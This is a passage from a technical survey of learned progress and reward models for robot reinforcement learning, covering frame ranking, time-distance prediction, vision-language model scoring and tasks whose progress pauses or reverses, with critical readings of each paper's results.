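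They suggest using image networks pretrained on other data to make the reward more robust. Liu and colleagues tested Rank2Reward as a baseline with a network pretrained on captioned images, but it still rewarded the midair window-opening described earlier too highly.

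## Learning how far apart two frames are in time

Frame ranking uses only which of two frames came first. The video also records how much time passed between them, and a network can learn to predict that instead. The reward is then larger for a step that makes more progress and negative for a step back.

In the five-frame drawer video, the time between two frames divided by the length of the whole video gives these targets:

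| From | To | Order | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drawer shut, hand at a distance | 2: hand on the handle | Better | +0.25 |
| 1: drawer shut, hand at a distance | 5: fully open | Better | +1.00 |
| 4: half open | 2: hand on the handle | Worse | −0.50 |

Ranking treats the first two rows alike, while the distances distinguish them. But the distances measure progress by how long the demonstrator took, which is a poor guide to how much each step matters. If a hand spends 60 frames reaching for the handle and 5 frames pulling it, the reach earns twelve times as much reward as the pull, though only the pull opens the drawer.

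### Distance to the end of the demonstration

Lee and colleagues used the distance from each frame to the end of its video, which they call *goal proximity*. Their target for frame $t$ of a video with $T$ steps is $\delta^{T-t}$ with δ = 0.95, which is the discounted goal reward derived earlier. The target is 0.95 one step from the goal, 0.36 at 20 steps and 0.05 at 60 steps. The robot's reward is the rise in predicted proximity, so the reward is 0.05 for its last step and about 0.002 for a step taken 60 steps from the goal.

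They write that slow and fast demonstrations make the same task progress, but labels that count back from the end still depend on the demonstrator's speed. The same state is labeled 0.077 if a quick demonstrator needs 50 more steps and 0.006 if a slow one needs 100.

As mentioned earlier, they also train the network on the robot's own attempts, with a target of 0 for every state:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[(f(s_t)-\delta^{T-t})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[f(s_t)^2\big]$$

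Here $f$ is the predicted proximity. Successful attempts also get a target of 0, because the method can't recognize them. If the robot ends up behaving exactly like the expert, every state has two conflicting labels, and the best prediction is their average, $\delta^{T-t}/2$. The predictions still rank the states in the same order, but the rewards are half as large.

Lee and colleagues also train five copies of the network and subtract a small penalty where the copies disagree. They call combining proximity with the penalty synergistic, but their averages over four tasks hardly support this. Proximity with a difference reward improved on an adversarial baseline by 66.7 percent without the penalty and 68.7 percent with it.

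Lee and colleagues tested whether the reward works in situations missing from the demonstrations. In a maze of four rooms, the demonstrations covered a quarter of the possible starts and goals, and the agent had to handle all of them. After two million steps, it succeeded almost every time. An agent that copied the expert's actions, which Lee and colleagues' method does not use, succeeded about 60 percent of the time. On a simulated arm that picks up a block, their method succeeded about 80 percent of the time, against about 40 percent for copying. When they stopped updating the network during practice, the agent failed at this task.

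The difference reward did poorly on a task in which a robot hand rotates a block. An adversarial baseline did well because its rewards were mostly negative and success was the only way to end the episode early. Lee and colleagues' proximity score beat the baseline when they put it into the baseline's reward formula. The score was therefore useful, and the poor result came from how it was converted into a reward.

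In the arm and hand tasks, the network received exact positions of the robot and the block. The results are good evidence that predicting time to the goal works, but they don't show whether a network can make this prediction from camera images.

### Giving credit for shortcuts

Labeling all the robot's own states 0 also punishes shortcuts, a problem Li and colleagues raised for demonstrations given with poor controls. To address this, they first find the states in the robot's attempts where the network's prediction is reliable. They run the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the predictions vary. A state counts as reliable if its predictions vary no more than those for the most uncertain expert state.

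If an attempt passes through two reliable states, the program fills in the labels for the states between them. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route 20 steps from the goal and, 5 steps later, rejoins it 10 steps from the goal. The states along the way get the labels for 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10 steps left. The earlier rule would have pushed all the unfamiliar ones toward 0. States that don't lie between two reliable ones still get 0. Early in training, so do most of the others, until the network improves.

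In a small grid, the demonstrators could move only along rows and columns, while the agent could also move diagonally. Only this method found the diagonal shortcut. In a continuous maze where demonstrators had a tenth of the agent's acceleration, the method needed 100 steps on average, compared with 113 for goal proximity without the remedy.

The remedy depends on the network's predictions being inconsistent when they are wrong. If its predictions for an unfamiliar state are consistent but mistaken, that state becomes an anchor and spreads the error to neighboring states. The method also gives steadily rising labels to the states in a pointless detour between two reliable states, so it assumes that later is better even when the robot is wandering.

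### A position between a start and a goal

In 2025, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, trained one network on camera images from several tasks at once. The network receives three frames, an initial one $o_i$, a current one $o_j$ and a goal $o_g$, and predicts how far along the current frame is:

$$\frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}$$

The middle frame of the drawer video scores 0.5 when the start is the shut drawer and the goal is the fully open drawer, and 0.67 when the goal is the half-open drawer. The goal image identifies the task, so Ayalew and colleagues did not need a separate network for each task, whereas Rank2Reward does.

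The network predicts a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, because shaky cameras and repeated movements make some frames hard to place. The reward is the mean minus 0.4 times the curve's *entropy*, a measure of its spread. An estimate of 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.85, while a higher but less certain estimate of 0.9 with a spread of 0.3 gives 0.81, so the robot does slightly better to stay where the network is more certain. Because the reward depends on the state the robot is in, the robot can gain by hovering instead of finishing if attempts end at success.

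Like Lee and colleagues, they lower the score on the robot's own frames during practice, but more gently. Their *push-back* sets the target for such a frame to 0.9 times the network's current estimate, while the network keeps training on expert frames with their original labels. If the robot comes to match the expert, and the two kinds of frame are equally common and weighted equally in training, the prediction settles at 1/1.1, or 91 percent, of the expert's label. A target of 0 would lower it to half.

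Ayalew and colleagues trained robots on six simulated Meta-World tasks using only the learned reward, with 100 expert videos per task and 1.5 million steps of practice. On opening a drawer and hammering, their method needed a tenth of those steps to earn more reward than the baselines. On opening a door and inserting a peg, almost all the other methods failed. Push-back helped most on opening a door and hammering.

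Push-back hurt performance on reaching, the simplest task. The robot's success rate peaked within the first tenth of training, and its return then declined more than it did without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back penalized a robot that already behaved much like the expert. Any method that marks down the robot's own frames has this weakness, because it cannot tell good attempts from bad ones. Ayalew and colleagues also attribute the failure of time-contrastive networks on every task to the lack of updates during practice. But their own network without push-back, which also gets no updates during practice, beat every baseline on reaching and opening a drawer.

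For the tests on a real arm, the network was trained on more than a million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person videos of people cooking, and no robot images. Each of the four tasks had 40 recorded robot demonstrations, half of them failures, such as missing a drawer handle by a few centimeters. A policy learned to copy all 40, weighting each moment by the learned score. Over 20 trials per task, this weighting did better on average than weighting by VIP, R3M or a score from a vision-language model, and much better than plain copying on the harder tasks.

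That last gain is puzzlingly large. Ayalew and colleagues give the weight as $e^{0.1\,r}$, where $r$ is the score. A frame with a score of 1 would then count only about 1.1 times as much as a frame with a score of 0, so the weighted training would hardly differ from plain copying. Either the program used a different formula or something other than the weights caused part of the improvement.

### Signed distance between any two frames

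TimeRewarder, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs neither a goal image nor a starting frame. Its network takes two frames, $u$ and $v$, from a video of $T$ frames and predicts

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

which lies between −1 and 1 and gives the distances in the drawer table. Three choices in the training matter.

The network trains on pairs of frames in both orders, so it has to predict negative numbers for half of them. The demonstrations contain no failures, but reversed pairs are an easy substitute, since a drawer that goes from open to shut looks like a robot undoing its work. Reversed pairs also help with pauses. If a demonstrator stands still, two frames from the pause look identical. Their labels are as often positive as negative and average to 0, so the network learns to give no credit for standing still. With forward pairs only, the average would be positive.

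Second, the program picks pairs of nearby frames more often, because the robot's reward will come from neighboring frames. It chooses a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In a video of 101 frames, about 19 percent of the training pairs are neighbors, compared with 2 percent if every pair were equally likely.

Third, the network predicts a distribution over 20 bins between −1 and 1 instead of a single number. A *two-hot* target divides the weight between the two bins nearest to the true value. One step forward in the 101-frame video is a distance of 0.01, which falls between the bin centers near −0.05 and +0.05, so the upper bin gets about 60 percent of the weight and the lower one about 40 percent. For one step back, the shares are reversed.

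During practice the network stays fixed. At each step it compares the robot's previous image with its new one, and the predicted distance is the reward. The robot also gets a bonus whenever the simulator reports success.

### Ten simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, including opening a door, pulling a lever, pushing a kettle with a stick and putting a basketball in a basket. For each task they recorded 100 videos of Meta-World's scripted controller, but not its actions. The robot then practiced for 200,000 steps, and they repeated every run with eight random seeds.

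The robot learned nine of the ten tasks almost perfectly. On nine tasks, TimeRewarder also had the highest final success rate and learned fastest of all the methods compared, including Rank2Reward, VIP and PROGRESSOR. It also beat Meta-World's handwritten reward on nine tasks, but 200,000 steps is a short run, and the handwritten reward might catch up in a longer one.

They do not name the task that fell short or explain why it did. They say the method is limited on tasks with a lot of back-and-forth movement, where two moments can look alike, and suggest giving the network a series of recent frames.

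To check the three training choices, they removed each in turn:

| Choice | Replacement | Tasks that suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in both orders | Forward pairs only | Stick push, basketball |
| More pairs with short gaps | Equal chance for all gaps | Stick push, window opening |
| Two-hot targets | Direct prediction of the number | Basketball, removing a nut from a peg |

Without reversed pairs, the network rated failed grasps too highly. Liu and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to tasks with a long approach followed by a brief decisive movement, such as lifting the ball, which they say direct prediction smooths over.

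The comparison with a network that scores single frames, mentioned earlier, is harder to interpret because that network also lacked the reversed pairs and the preference for short gaps, neither of which makes sense for single frames. The result therefore does not isolate the value of comparing two frames.

They also added reversed frames to PROGRESSOR's training. This helped with closing a window and opening a drawer, but it was still well behind on basketball and stick pushing. PROGRESSOR's fraction can become a large negative number when frames are reversed. If frame 41 is the start, frame 42 is the goal and frame 1 is the current frame, the label is −40, because the current frame is 40 steps before the start and the start is only one step from the goal. Dividing by the length of the whole video instead keeps every label between −1 and 1.

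### What the success signal contributed

Liu and colleagues report that every reinforcement learning baseline on the ten tasks received the same kind of success bonus, so the bonus does not explain why TimeRewarder beat them. But TimeRewarder's near-perfect results came from the learned reward and the bonus together. The bonus is ten times the largest learned reward in the early attempts, so it outweighs the reward for any ordinary step of progress once the robot has succeeded. The learned reward therefore matters most before that point, when it leads the robot to its first successes, and a somewhat inaccurate score may be good enough for this.

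It is unclear how well the learned reward does without the bonus on tasks other than cube pushing. As mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues say there were no successes without the bonus. But that statement directly follows a sentence introducing BCO, an extra baseline that guesses the demonstrator's missing actions and copies them, so it may describe only BCO. The paper shows the other results as curves without discussing them.

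A simulator provides the success signal automatically, but a real robot needs another source for it. Liu and colleagues suggest human labels or a vision-language model. Either would add work or errors that the simulated results don't include.

### From scripted videos to messier ones

A hundred videos from a scripted controller are unusually clean training data. The controller follows the same plan each time and doesn't hesitate, so the time labels track progress closely. Liu and colleagues made the data more varied by widening the range of starting positions for the robot and the objects. As a result, two baselines that match the robot's attempts to demonstrations did poorly. Liu and colleagues explain that with the usual narrow range, these methods can align attempts by appearance because everything starts in nearly the same place. The wider range is more realistic, but it also means the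 size of TimeRewarder's lead over these baselines depends on the range its developers chose.

They also tested human videos on three tasks, building real copies of the simulated scenes and filming people doing each task 20 times from a fixed camera and 20 times from varying positions. Human videos alone gave low success rates, and so did a single simulated demonstration. Combining the one demonstration with 20 human videos worked much better. When the robot already had 100 simulated demonstrations, adding human videos only made learning slightly faster. Human video can therefore make up for a shortage of robot demonstrations, at least if people film it to match the task.

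None of these tests varied the quality of the demonstrations, and some of the method's choices suit clean data. Like the label $t/T$, the signed distance gives a movement less credit in a slower video and counts a slip as progress. The preference for short gaps probably makes slips more harmful, because a brief slip has little effect on the label of a pair that spans the whole video but determines the labels of pairs inside the slip.

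The better evidence on untidy video comes from Ayalew and colleagues, who trained a network on videos of ordinary cooking and still got useful scores for a robot arm. But the robot only copied recorded actions, so it could not have found new movements that the network would overrate.

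## Estimating percentage complete with large video models

The networks described so far take a few images at a time, and most work only on the tasks they were trained on. A vision-language model can take thirty frames of a video along with a sentence such as "open the drawer" and estimate the percentage complete at each frame, often for tasks it has never seen. But if the frames arrive in order, the model can output rising percentages based only on each frame's position, whatever the frame shows.

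For the five-frame drawer video, the answers 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 are correct, but a model that only counts frames would give the same answers for five frames of an arm waving at a shut drawer, where they are wrong. Training on time labels does not correct this. The label $t/T$ depends only on position, so a network that knows the position and the length can reach zero error without looking at the scene. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had not been trained on such labels, also tended to give a straight rising line for every video when asked for progress on ordered frames. They suspect that this tendency comes from its earlier training on ordered video.

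### Shuffling the frames

Ma, who also led the work on VIP, and his colleagues removed the cue by shuffling the frames. Their method, *Generative Value Learning* (GVL), needs no training. It reduces a video to 30 frames and gives the model the first one, followed by the frames in random order and a description of the task. The model then writes a percentage for each shuffled frame and can take its earlier answers into account. The first frame stays in place because many videos make sense in either direction. Without it, frames of a drawer opening could equally show a drawer closing.

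Suppose the model sees the shut drawer first and then the other four frames in the order 4, 2, 5, 3:

| Frame shown | Answer from the scene | Answer from counting |
|---|---|---|
| 4: half open | 75 | 25 |
| 2: hand on the handle | 25 | 50 |
| 5: fully open | 100 | 75 |
| 3: open by a finger's width | 50 | 100 |

To check the answers, the program puts the frames back in their true order and computes *Spearman's rank correlation*

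$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of frames and $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's true rank and the rank of its answer. Answers from the scene give 1, and a perfectly reversed order would give −1. Counting gives 0 here, and it also gives 0 on average over all possible shuffles. Ma and colleagues call the rank correlation for a video its value-order correlation (VOC), a measure that a later section examines.

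Shuffling removes only the position cue. If the daylight fades during a recording, the model can still sort the frames by brightness.

### What GVL could and could not order

Ma and colleagues tested GVL on 20 recordings from each of 50 robot datasets in the Open X-Embodiment collection. Most correlations were clearly positive. LIV, an earlier model that compares embeddings of images and task descriptions, scored no better than random when the goal was a sentence. On one dataset, GVL's average correlation was 0.74, but it fell to −0.08 when the researchers asked the model about one frame at a time, so the model needs the frames together.

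The median correlation was only 0.12 on 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt also contained one shuffled example of the same task with the correct percentages. Examples from videos of people doing the task also helped.

The best evidence for shuffling comes from failed attempts. Ma and colleagues ran a policy that succeeded about half the time on six simulated two-armed tasks. With shuffled frames, successful attempts tended to have higher correlations than failed ones. With ordered frames, the correlations were similar. Accepting attempts with a correlation of at least 0.5 was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded. Policies that copied only the accepted attempts also did better.

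GVL was less reliable for comparing whole datasets. The DROID dataset had an average correlation of −0.01, but the researchers found that many of its low-scoring recordings barely showed the robot or the objects. A low correlation can therefore mean a poor camera view instead of poor behavior. RoboNet, which contains a lot of aimless robot motion, averaged −0.85. Ma and colleagues attribute this to recordings without a smooth order in time, but that doesn't explain why the model consistently put the frames in reverse, since such recordings should average around 0.

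They also used rises in the percentage to weight recorded actions. Over seven real two-armed tasks with ten trials each, policies trained this way averaged 5.7 successes out of ten, against 5.4 for plain copying. The weighting helped on four tasks and made no difference on one. It hurt on opening a drawer and removing gears, where the camera's view from above was too coarse to show progress. Ten trials per task are too few to establish such a small average gain.

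### Rewinding a demonstration

GVL processes a whole recording at once, so it is better suited to scoring finished attempts than to giving a robot a reward at every step. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a smaller network that takes an instruction and the frames so far, in order. The network learns to output $t/T$ when the video matches the instruction, and 0 for every frame when it does not.

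The network is a *transformer*, which treats its inputs as an unordered set unless each one carries a code for its position. If every frame had a code, the network could predict progress from the codes alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a code on only the first frame, which still lets the network distinguish a push from a pull.

This doesn't completely remove the cue, because a network can still infer how many frames have passed. For example, if the first frame carries a 1 and all others carry a 0, a network that averages these numbers gets 1 after one frame, 0.5 after two and 0.2 after five.

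The second measure, *video rewind*, makes that count a poor guide. The program plays a demonstration forward to a randomly chosen frame and then backward for a random number of frames. The labels rise and then fall. For the drawer, one such clip might be:

| Position in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of the original video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Label | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

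The sixth image has the same label as the second, so a network that only counts images would mislabel it. Liu and colleagues used reversed pairs of frames in a similar way, but here the network sees the whole sequence of events that led to the setback.

To test both measures, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward on 20 Meta-World tasks, with five demonstrations each, and about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. They collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 other Meta-World tasks and checked whether the reward ranked the three kinds correctly. They compared its ranking accuracy with how well the score followed frame order in successful demonstrations of tasks outside the training set.

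| Version | Order of frames in new demonstrations | Ranking of failed, near and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Position codes on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Both columns give rank correlations. When every frame had a position code, the scores followed the demonstrations more closely but separated good attempts from bad ones less well. This would be expected if the network was partly counting frames, as Zhang and colleagues suspect.

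### Learning a new task from a sentence

Zhang and colleagues first used the learned reward to train a policy on their demonstrations. The robot then practiced a new task described only by a sentence. On eight new Meta-World tasks, the success rate after 100,000 steps was 79 percent, averaged over the middle half of the runs. It was 40 percent with the next best reward, which came from a vision-language model trained to score later frames higher, and close to zero with only a bonus for success.

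On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. With the other model's reward, it rose only from 8 to 10 percent. Three of the five tasks tested the robot on something new: heavy visual clutter, an unfamiliar arrangement of objects and unfamiliar wording.

These results have two limits. The researchers chose simulated tasks on which the starting policy already behaved reasonably, and they report that the reward did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong task. They also relied on a success signal, which a person supplied in the real-robot tests. Because the robot received the score itself at every step and the attempt ended at success, the bonus for success had to be large enough that finishing earned more reward than hovering near completion.

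### Falling is not lifting in reverse

Zhang and colleagues explain rewinding with the example of a robot picking up a cup. Played backward from the moment of the grasp, the video looks as though the robot tried to grasp the cup and then dropped it. The resemblance is only rough, because in the rewound video the gripper lowers the cup at the speed it lifted it, and the cup is standing upright on the table when the fingers open. A dropped cup leaves the fingers in midair, speeds up, hits the table and may roll away or break.

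Rewinding only reorders the frames of a successful video, so it adds no new images. Successful demonstrations don't show a cup lying on its side or beads scattered across a table, so those states remain out of distribution even with rewinding. If the cup lands upright where it began, the scene matches an early frame and the score should fall, but there is no such guarantee if the cup rolls out of view.

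Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound sequences are physically implausible but argue that this does no harm, because the robot will never encounter them in practice. That addresses the concern about bad training examples, but rewinding may still leave out failures that the robot will encounter. The improvement in ranking from 0.56 to 0.82 shows that rewinding helps with actual failed attempts in simulation, but the average does not separate drops from attempts that stalled or went the wrong way. A later section covers researchers who take their labels from real retries and reversals.

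### Rank correlation as the reward

In Rank-Then-Act, Maksyuta and colleagues kept GVL's shuffled frames but trained the model to order them. The model sees a fixed first frame and a shuffled set of later frames from an expert's video. It describes each shuffled frame in words and gives it a rank. It writes several answers for the same clip, and training makes answers with a higher Spearman correlation with the true order more likely. An answer that a program can't parse receives −1, the lowest possible score.

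The researchers then froze the model and used it to reward a game-playing agent. Every 15 steps, the program takes the last 15 frames, keeps the oldest as the anchor, and has the model rank the rest twice, shuffled differently each time. The reward is the average correlation between these rankings and the true order of the frames, and it is 0 at all other steps. The agent therefore gets a high reward when its recent frames look like progress in the right order, however much of the task is complete.

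This avoids having to make percentages comparable between videos, since scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and scores of 10, 40, 60 and 90 both give a correlation of 1. But it also ignores how much progress the agent made. An agent that advances in perfect order and finishes in 60 steps gets four rewards of 1, while one that spreads the same progress over 120 steps gets eight. A slower agent can therefore get more total reward, as long as the frames differ enough for the model to order them. The effect was probably small in the Game Boy tests because attempts ended after 64 steps.

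Most of those tests used Catrap, a puzzle game in which a wrong move can lead to a dead end. The figures are success rates averaged over five training runs, except those in the second row, which are averaged over three.

| Reward | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Kirby, opening stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, model trained on expert videos | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Correlation, model trained on robot-arm videos | 100% | 87% | 53% | 13% |
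| Correlation, same model untrained | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | Not tested |
| True success signal | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |

The training mattered, because the untrained model was nearly useless on levels 4 and 6. Gemini, a much stronger model, did no better without the training. The learned reward also beat the game's own success signal on Catrap, probably because that signal gives no feedback until the first success. However, the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 points on level 4 in the first row.

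The strangest result is in the second row, where a model trained on Meta-World videos of robot arms gave a reward at least as good as one trained on the games. It can't have learned from those videos how to solve a Catrap puzzle. It may have learned something simpler, such as ranking frames by how much the scene has changed since the anchor. That would work well in a puzzle where most useful moves take the character somewhere new, but badly where a wrong path does too. Maksyuta and colleagues show one such case, in which a model trained on a different level gave a reward of 0.66 to a character that walked left into a dead end.

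Their test with edited videos fits the same explanation. They combined forward and reversed parts of a recording so that the scene went back and forth without overall progress. With one-second windows, the accumulated reward still rose. The oldest frame in each window always serves as the start, so brief backward motion can look like a beginning followed by change. Windows of three to five seconds mostly removed the error, and longer ones gave almost no reward in either direction. The researchers did not train an agent to see whether it would learn to loop.

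Beyond the games, the correlation reward beat Rank2Reward in a simulated maze. On six Meta-World tasks, it did better than Rank2Reward's ranking part alone, but worse than versions that added a classifier to keep the robot near the demonstrations. Maksyuta and colleagues attribute this to high rewards for attempts in which the robot moved plausibly but failed. When both methods used the classifier, they performed similarly, though the correlation reward did better at opening and closing a door. It also used a single trained model for all six tasks.

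### A grade from 1 to 5

Both GVL and Rank-Then-Act use only the order of frames. Two models from 2026 add failures, in different ways. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a vision-language model to read a video of a whole attempt and output a single grade:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change toward the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but major or several requirements missing |
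| 4 | One minor requirement missing |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Grades were chosen after a test on three simulated tasks. Robots learned faster from a model trained to estimate progress than from one trained only to judge success or failure. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous number, and people find them easier to assign consistently.

Most robot recordings show successes, which would all receive a 5. The researchers used them to make examples with lower grades in two ways. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as partial progress toward "place pepper in the shelf" and no progress toward "clean the pot on the stove." They also kept the instruction and cut the video short at chosen points, so that a drawer video, for example, ends with the drawer half open. A vision-language model then discarded examples whose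 grade did not fit the definitions above.

Clipping assumes that a video that ends earlier shows less progress. But the grade has to match the final scene, so clipping doesn't treat half the time as half the task. Like rewinding, it adds no images that weren't in the original video. Real failures came from RoboArena, a set of robot trials that people had scored from 0 to 100.

The larger of the two trained models was off by 0.67 of a grade on average on a test set that people had checked, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 0.89 for the same model before training. For the smaller model, the researchers also measured what the artificial failures contributed:

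| Training data | Average error, whole test set | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Without clipped videos or changed instructions | 1.45 | 0.80 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses one kind of robot, is too narrow to train a general model, and that the artificial examples make up for this. But much of the test set was made by the same two methods as those examples, which gives a model trained on them an advantage. On RoboArena's real attempts, the artificial failures made no difference. The ablation is therefore good evidence that the model needs to be trained to match a video to its instruction, but weak evidence that clipping teaches a model to recognize natural failures.

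A grade given at the end also can't guide the robot during the attempt. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward filters finished attempts well but was the worst of the tested models at detecting progress that a robot makes and then loses.

### Progress, success and preference in one model

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. The group is different from the one behind the survey, and several of its members had worked on ReWiND. A failed recording has no obvious time labels, because nobody knows how much of the task the robot had completed at each frame. But a successful attempt at the same task is clearly better, so the researchers trained the model on such comparisons as well as on time labels.

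For each frame of a video, Robometer estimates progress between 0 and 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one better carries out the instruction. The progress target for a successful demonstration is $t/T$, spread over two neighboring bins as in TimeRewarder. The success target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for the others. Because operators sometimes leave the camera running after the task is done, the researchers watched ten recordings from each source to estimate where the task ends.

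The comparisons come from three sources:

- a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different known amounts of progress
- two videos with different instructions, where the model receives only one of the instructions and the other video gets a progress target of 0
- a forward clip and a rewound version of it, with falling progress targets for the rewound part

Every clip contains eight frames, so the model can't treat a longer video as a better one. When Robometer scores a robot during practice, the program repeatedly picks frames between the start and the present, including both ends. Once the attempt is long enough to fill a clip, the current frame is the last of the eight, so a model that judged progress only by a frame's position in the clip would give every moment the same score.

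In Rank2Reward, each comparison directly pushes two scores apart. Robometer instead predicts the preference with an output separate from its progress output. The formula does not require the better video to get the higher progress score. A comparison can affect that score only by changing the layers that the two outputs share, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

The researchers tested three versions on recordings from six new scenes. *Kendall's τ* is the share of pairs that the final score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The last column is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

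| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Time labels and comparisons, no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Time labels, comparisons and failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means the model ordered about 66 percent of pairs correctly, and a τ of 0.64 means 82 percent. Comparisons therefore improved the progress score considerably, even without a direct link between the two outputs. The correlation with time barely changed, although the three versions differed greatly in how well they distinguished success from failure.

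Much of the gain came from comparisons made from successful recordings, before the model had seen any failed ones. Adding real failures then gave a smaller but clear improvement. Unlike clipped or rewound videos, real failures can show a spill or an object on the floor.

Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer on RoboReward's data. Its τ was 0.55, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for RoboReward's two models, so the training method accounts for part of the difference. The measure somewhat favors Robometer because RoboReward's five grades often produce ties, which count as neither right nor wrong and pull τ toward 0. Researchers have also used Robometer and RoboReward as rewards for real robots, and a later section describes the results.

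The pretrained vision-language model also matters. An enlarged version of ReWiND's network, trained on the million recordings, had a τ of 0.01, no better than chance. The original small network had done well with five demonstrations per task in a familiar setting, but the enlarged one did not learn a general score from far more varied data.

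## Tasks whose progress pauses, repeats or reverses

Most of the rewards described so far, including those from large video models, use labels based on elapsed time. Real progress again means a fall in the number of steps that a good policy would still need. In a *non-monotonic task*, real progress pauses, repeats or reverses on the way to success, so a model can learn the wrong score even from a successful demonstration. Time labels mislead in the following six situations.

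| Situation | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary detour | A robot pulls a jammed peg partway out to try a better angle | The score falls, because the scene looks like an earlier stage |
| A scene that looks the same twice | A hand reaches for a drawer, puts an object inside and draws back | One image gets two labels, and the network learns their average |
| Pauses and uneven speed | One person smooths a T-shirt in seconds, another takes a minute | The same flat shirt gets different labels |
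| Mistake and recovery | A gripper drops a cup and picks it up again | The label rises while the cup falls |
| Interchangeable subtasks | A robot can attach four table legs in any order | The score discourages orders that nobody demonstrated |
| A condition that must last | A robot carries a full glass across a room | The glass is full in every frame, so no label reflects the cost of a spill |

The labels are wrong only for the T-shirt and the cup. In the drawer example, both labels are right, but the network has no record of what came before. For the table legs and the glass, the demonstrations leave out the states that matter. For the jammed peg, the network needs some sign of whether the peg is stuck, as well as examples of pulling it out.

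### The drawer image that appears twice

Liu and colleagues number the images in their drawer example $o_0, o_1, o_2, o_3, o_1$ and goal. As explained earlier, a network that sees one image at a time learns 2.5 steps left for both appearances of $o_1$, although the true numbers are 4 and 1. Suppose the reward for a step is the drop in the predicted number of steps left:

| Step | Correct reward | Reward from single images | Reward from pairs of images |
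|---|---|---|---|
| $o_0$ to $o_1$: reach | 1 | 2.5 | 2.15 |
| $o_1$ to $o_2$ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| $o_2$ to $o_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $o_3$ to $o_1$: draw back | 1 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| $o_1$ to goal | 1 | 2.5 | 2.15 |

With single images, the robot loses 0.5 for moving on from the reach and another 0.5 for drawing back, although both steps are necessary.

The last column estimates what TimeRewarder, which compares two frames, would learn from this video. The pair $o_1, o_2$ occurs in training with two labels, because $o_2$ is one step ahead of the first $o_1$ and two steps behind the second. If both labels counted equally, the average would again be −0.5. But TimeRewarder trains more often on short gaps, so the correct label counts for more and the average is about −0.15, which removes most of the penalty. This estimate assumes that the program first picks a gap and then chooses evenly among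 the pairs with that gap.

Each column adds up to 5, so a robot that looks far enough ahead still gets the highest return by finishing. The penalty hurts learning before the robot has ever finished, because the right next step earns a negative reward. It also harms weighted copying, because a policy trained mainly on stretches where the score rises would get little practice at these two steps.

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the single image with a window of recent frames. One earlier frame is enough here, because the network then receives $o_0, o_1$ the first time and $o_3, o_1$ the second, and can learn 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The window must include the event that distinguishes the two moments. If the hand rests at $o_1$ for twenty frames, a window of ten shows only the resting hand. The policy needs the history too, because a robot that sees only $o_1$ can't tell whether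 to open the drawer or finish.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a running memory instead of a fixed window in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Their model, REMORA, has eight memory slots for each camera and updates them with every frame, and a learned gate controls how much old content they keep. A network with memory can also track elapsed time, the shortcut described in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, so memory doesn't guarantee that the network learns what happened.

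Even with a memory, the network may be unable to tell which stage the task is in, so REMORA predicts a probability for each level of progress. If it gives 0.2 and 0.8 equal probability, their average, 0.5, fits neither stage. The program instead picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate, so after an estimate of 0.75 it outputs 0.8. This keeps the score steady but can prolong an error. If 0.75 was wrong and the network keeps giving both levels equal probability, the output stays at 0.8.

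Wang and colleagues tested REMORA on parcel handling and on scanning and storing medicine bottles. They report that it was more accurate than SARM, a stage-based model. The bottle recordings are the better test of setbacks, because they contain 400 marked errors while the parcel recordings contain only 18.

### Stages of uneven length

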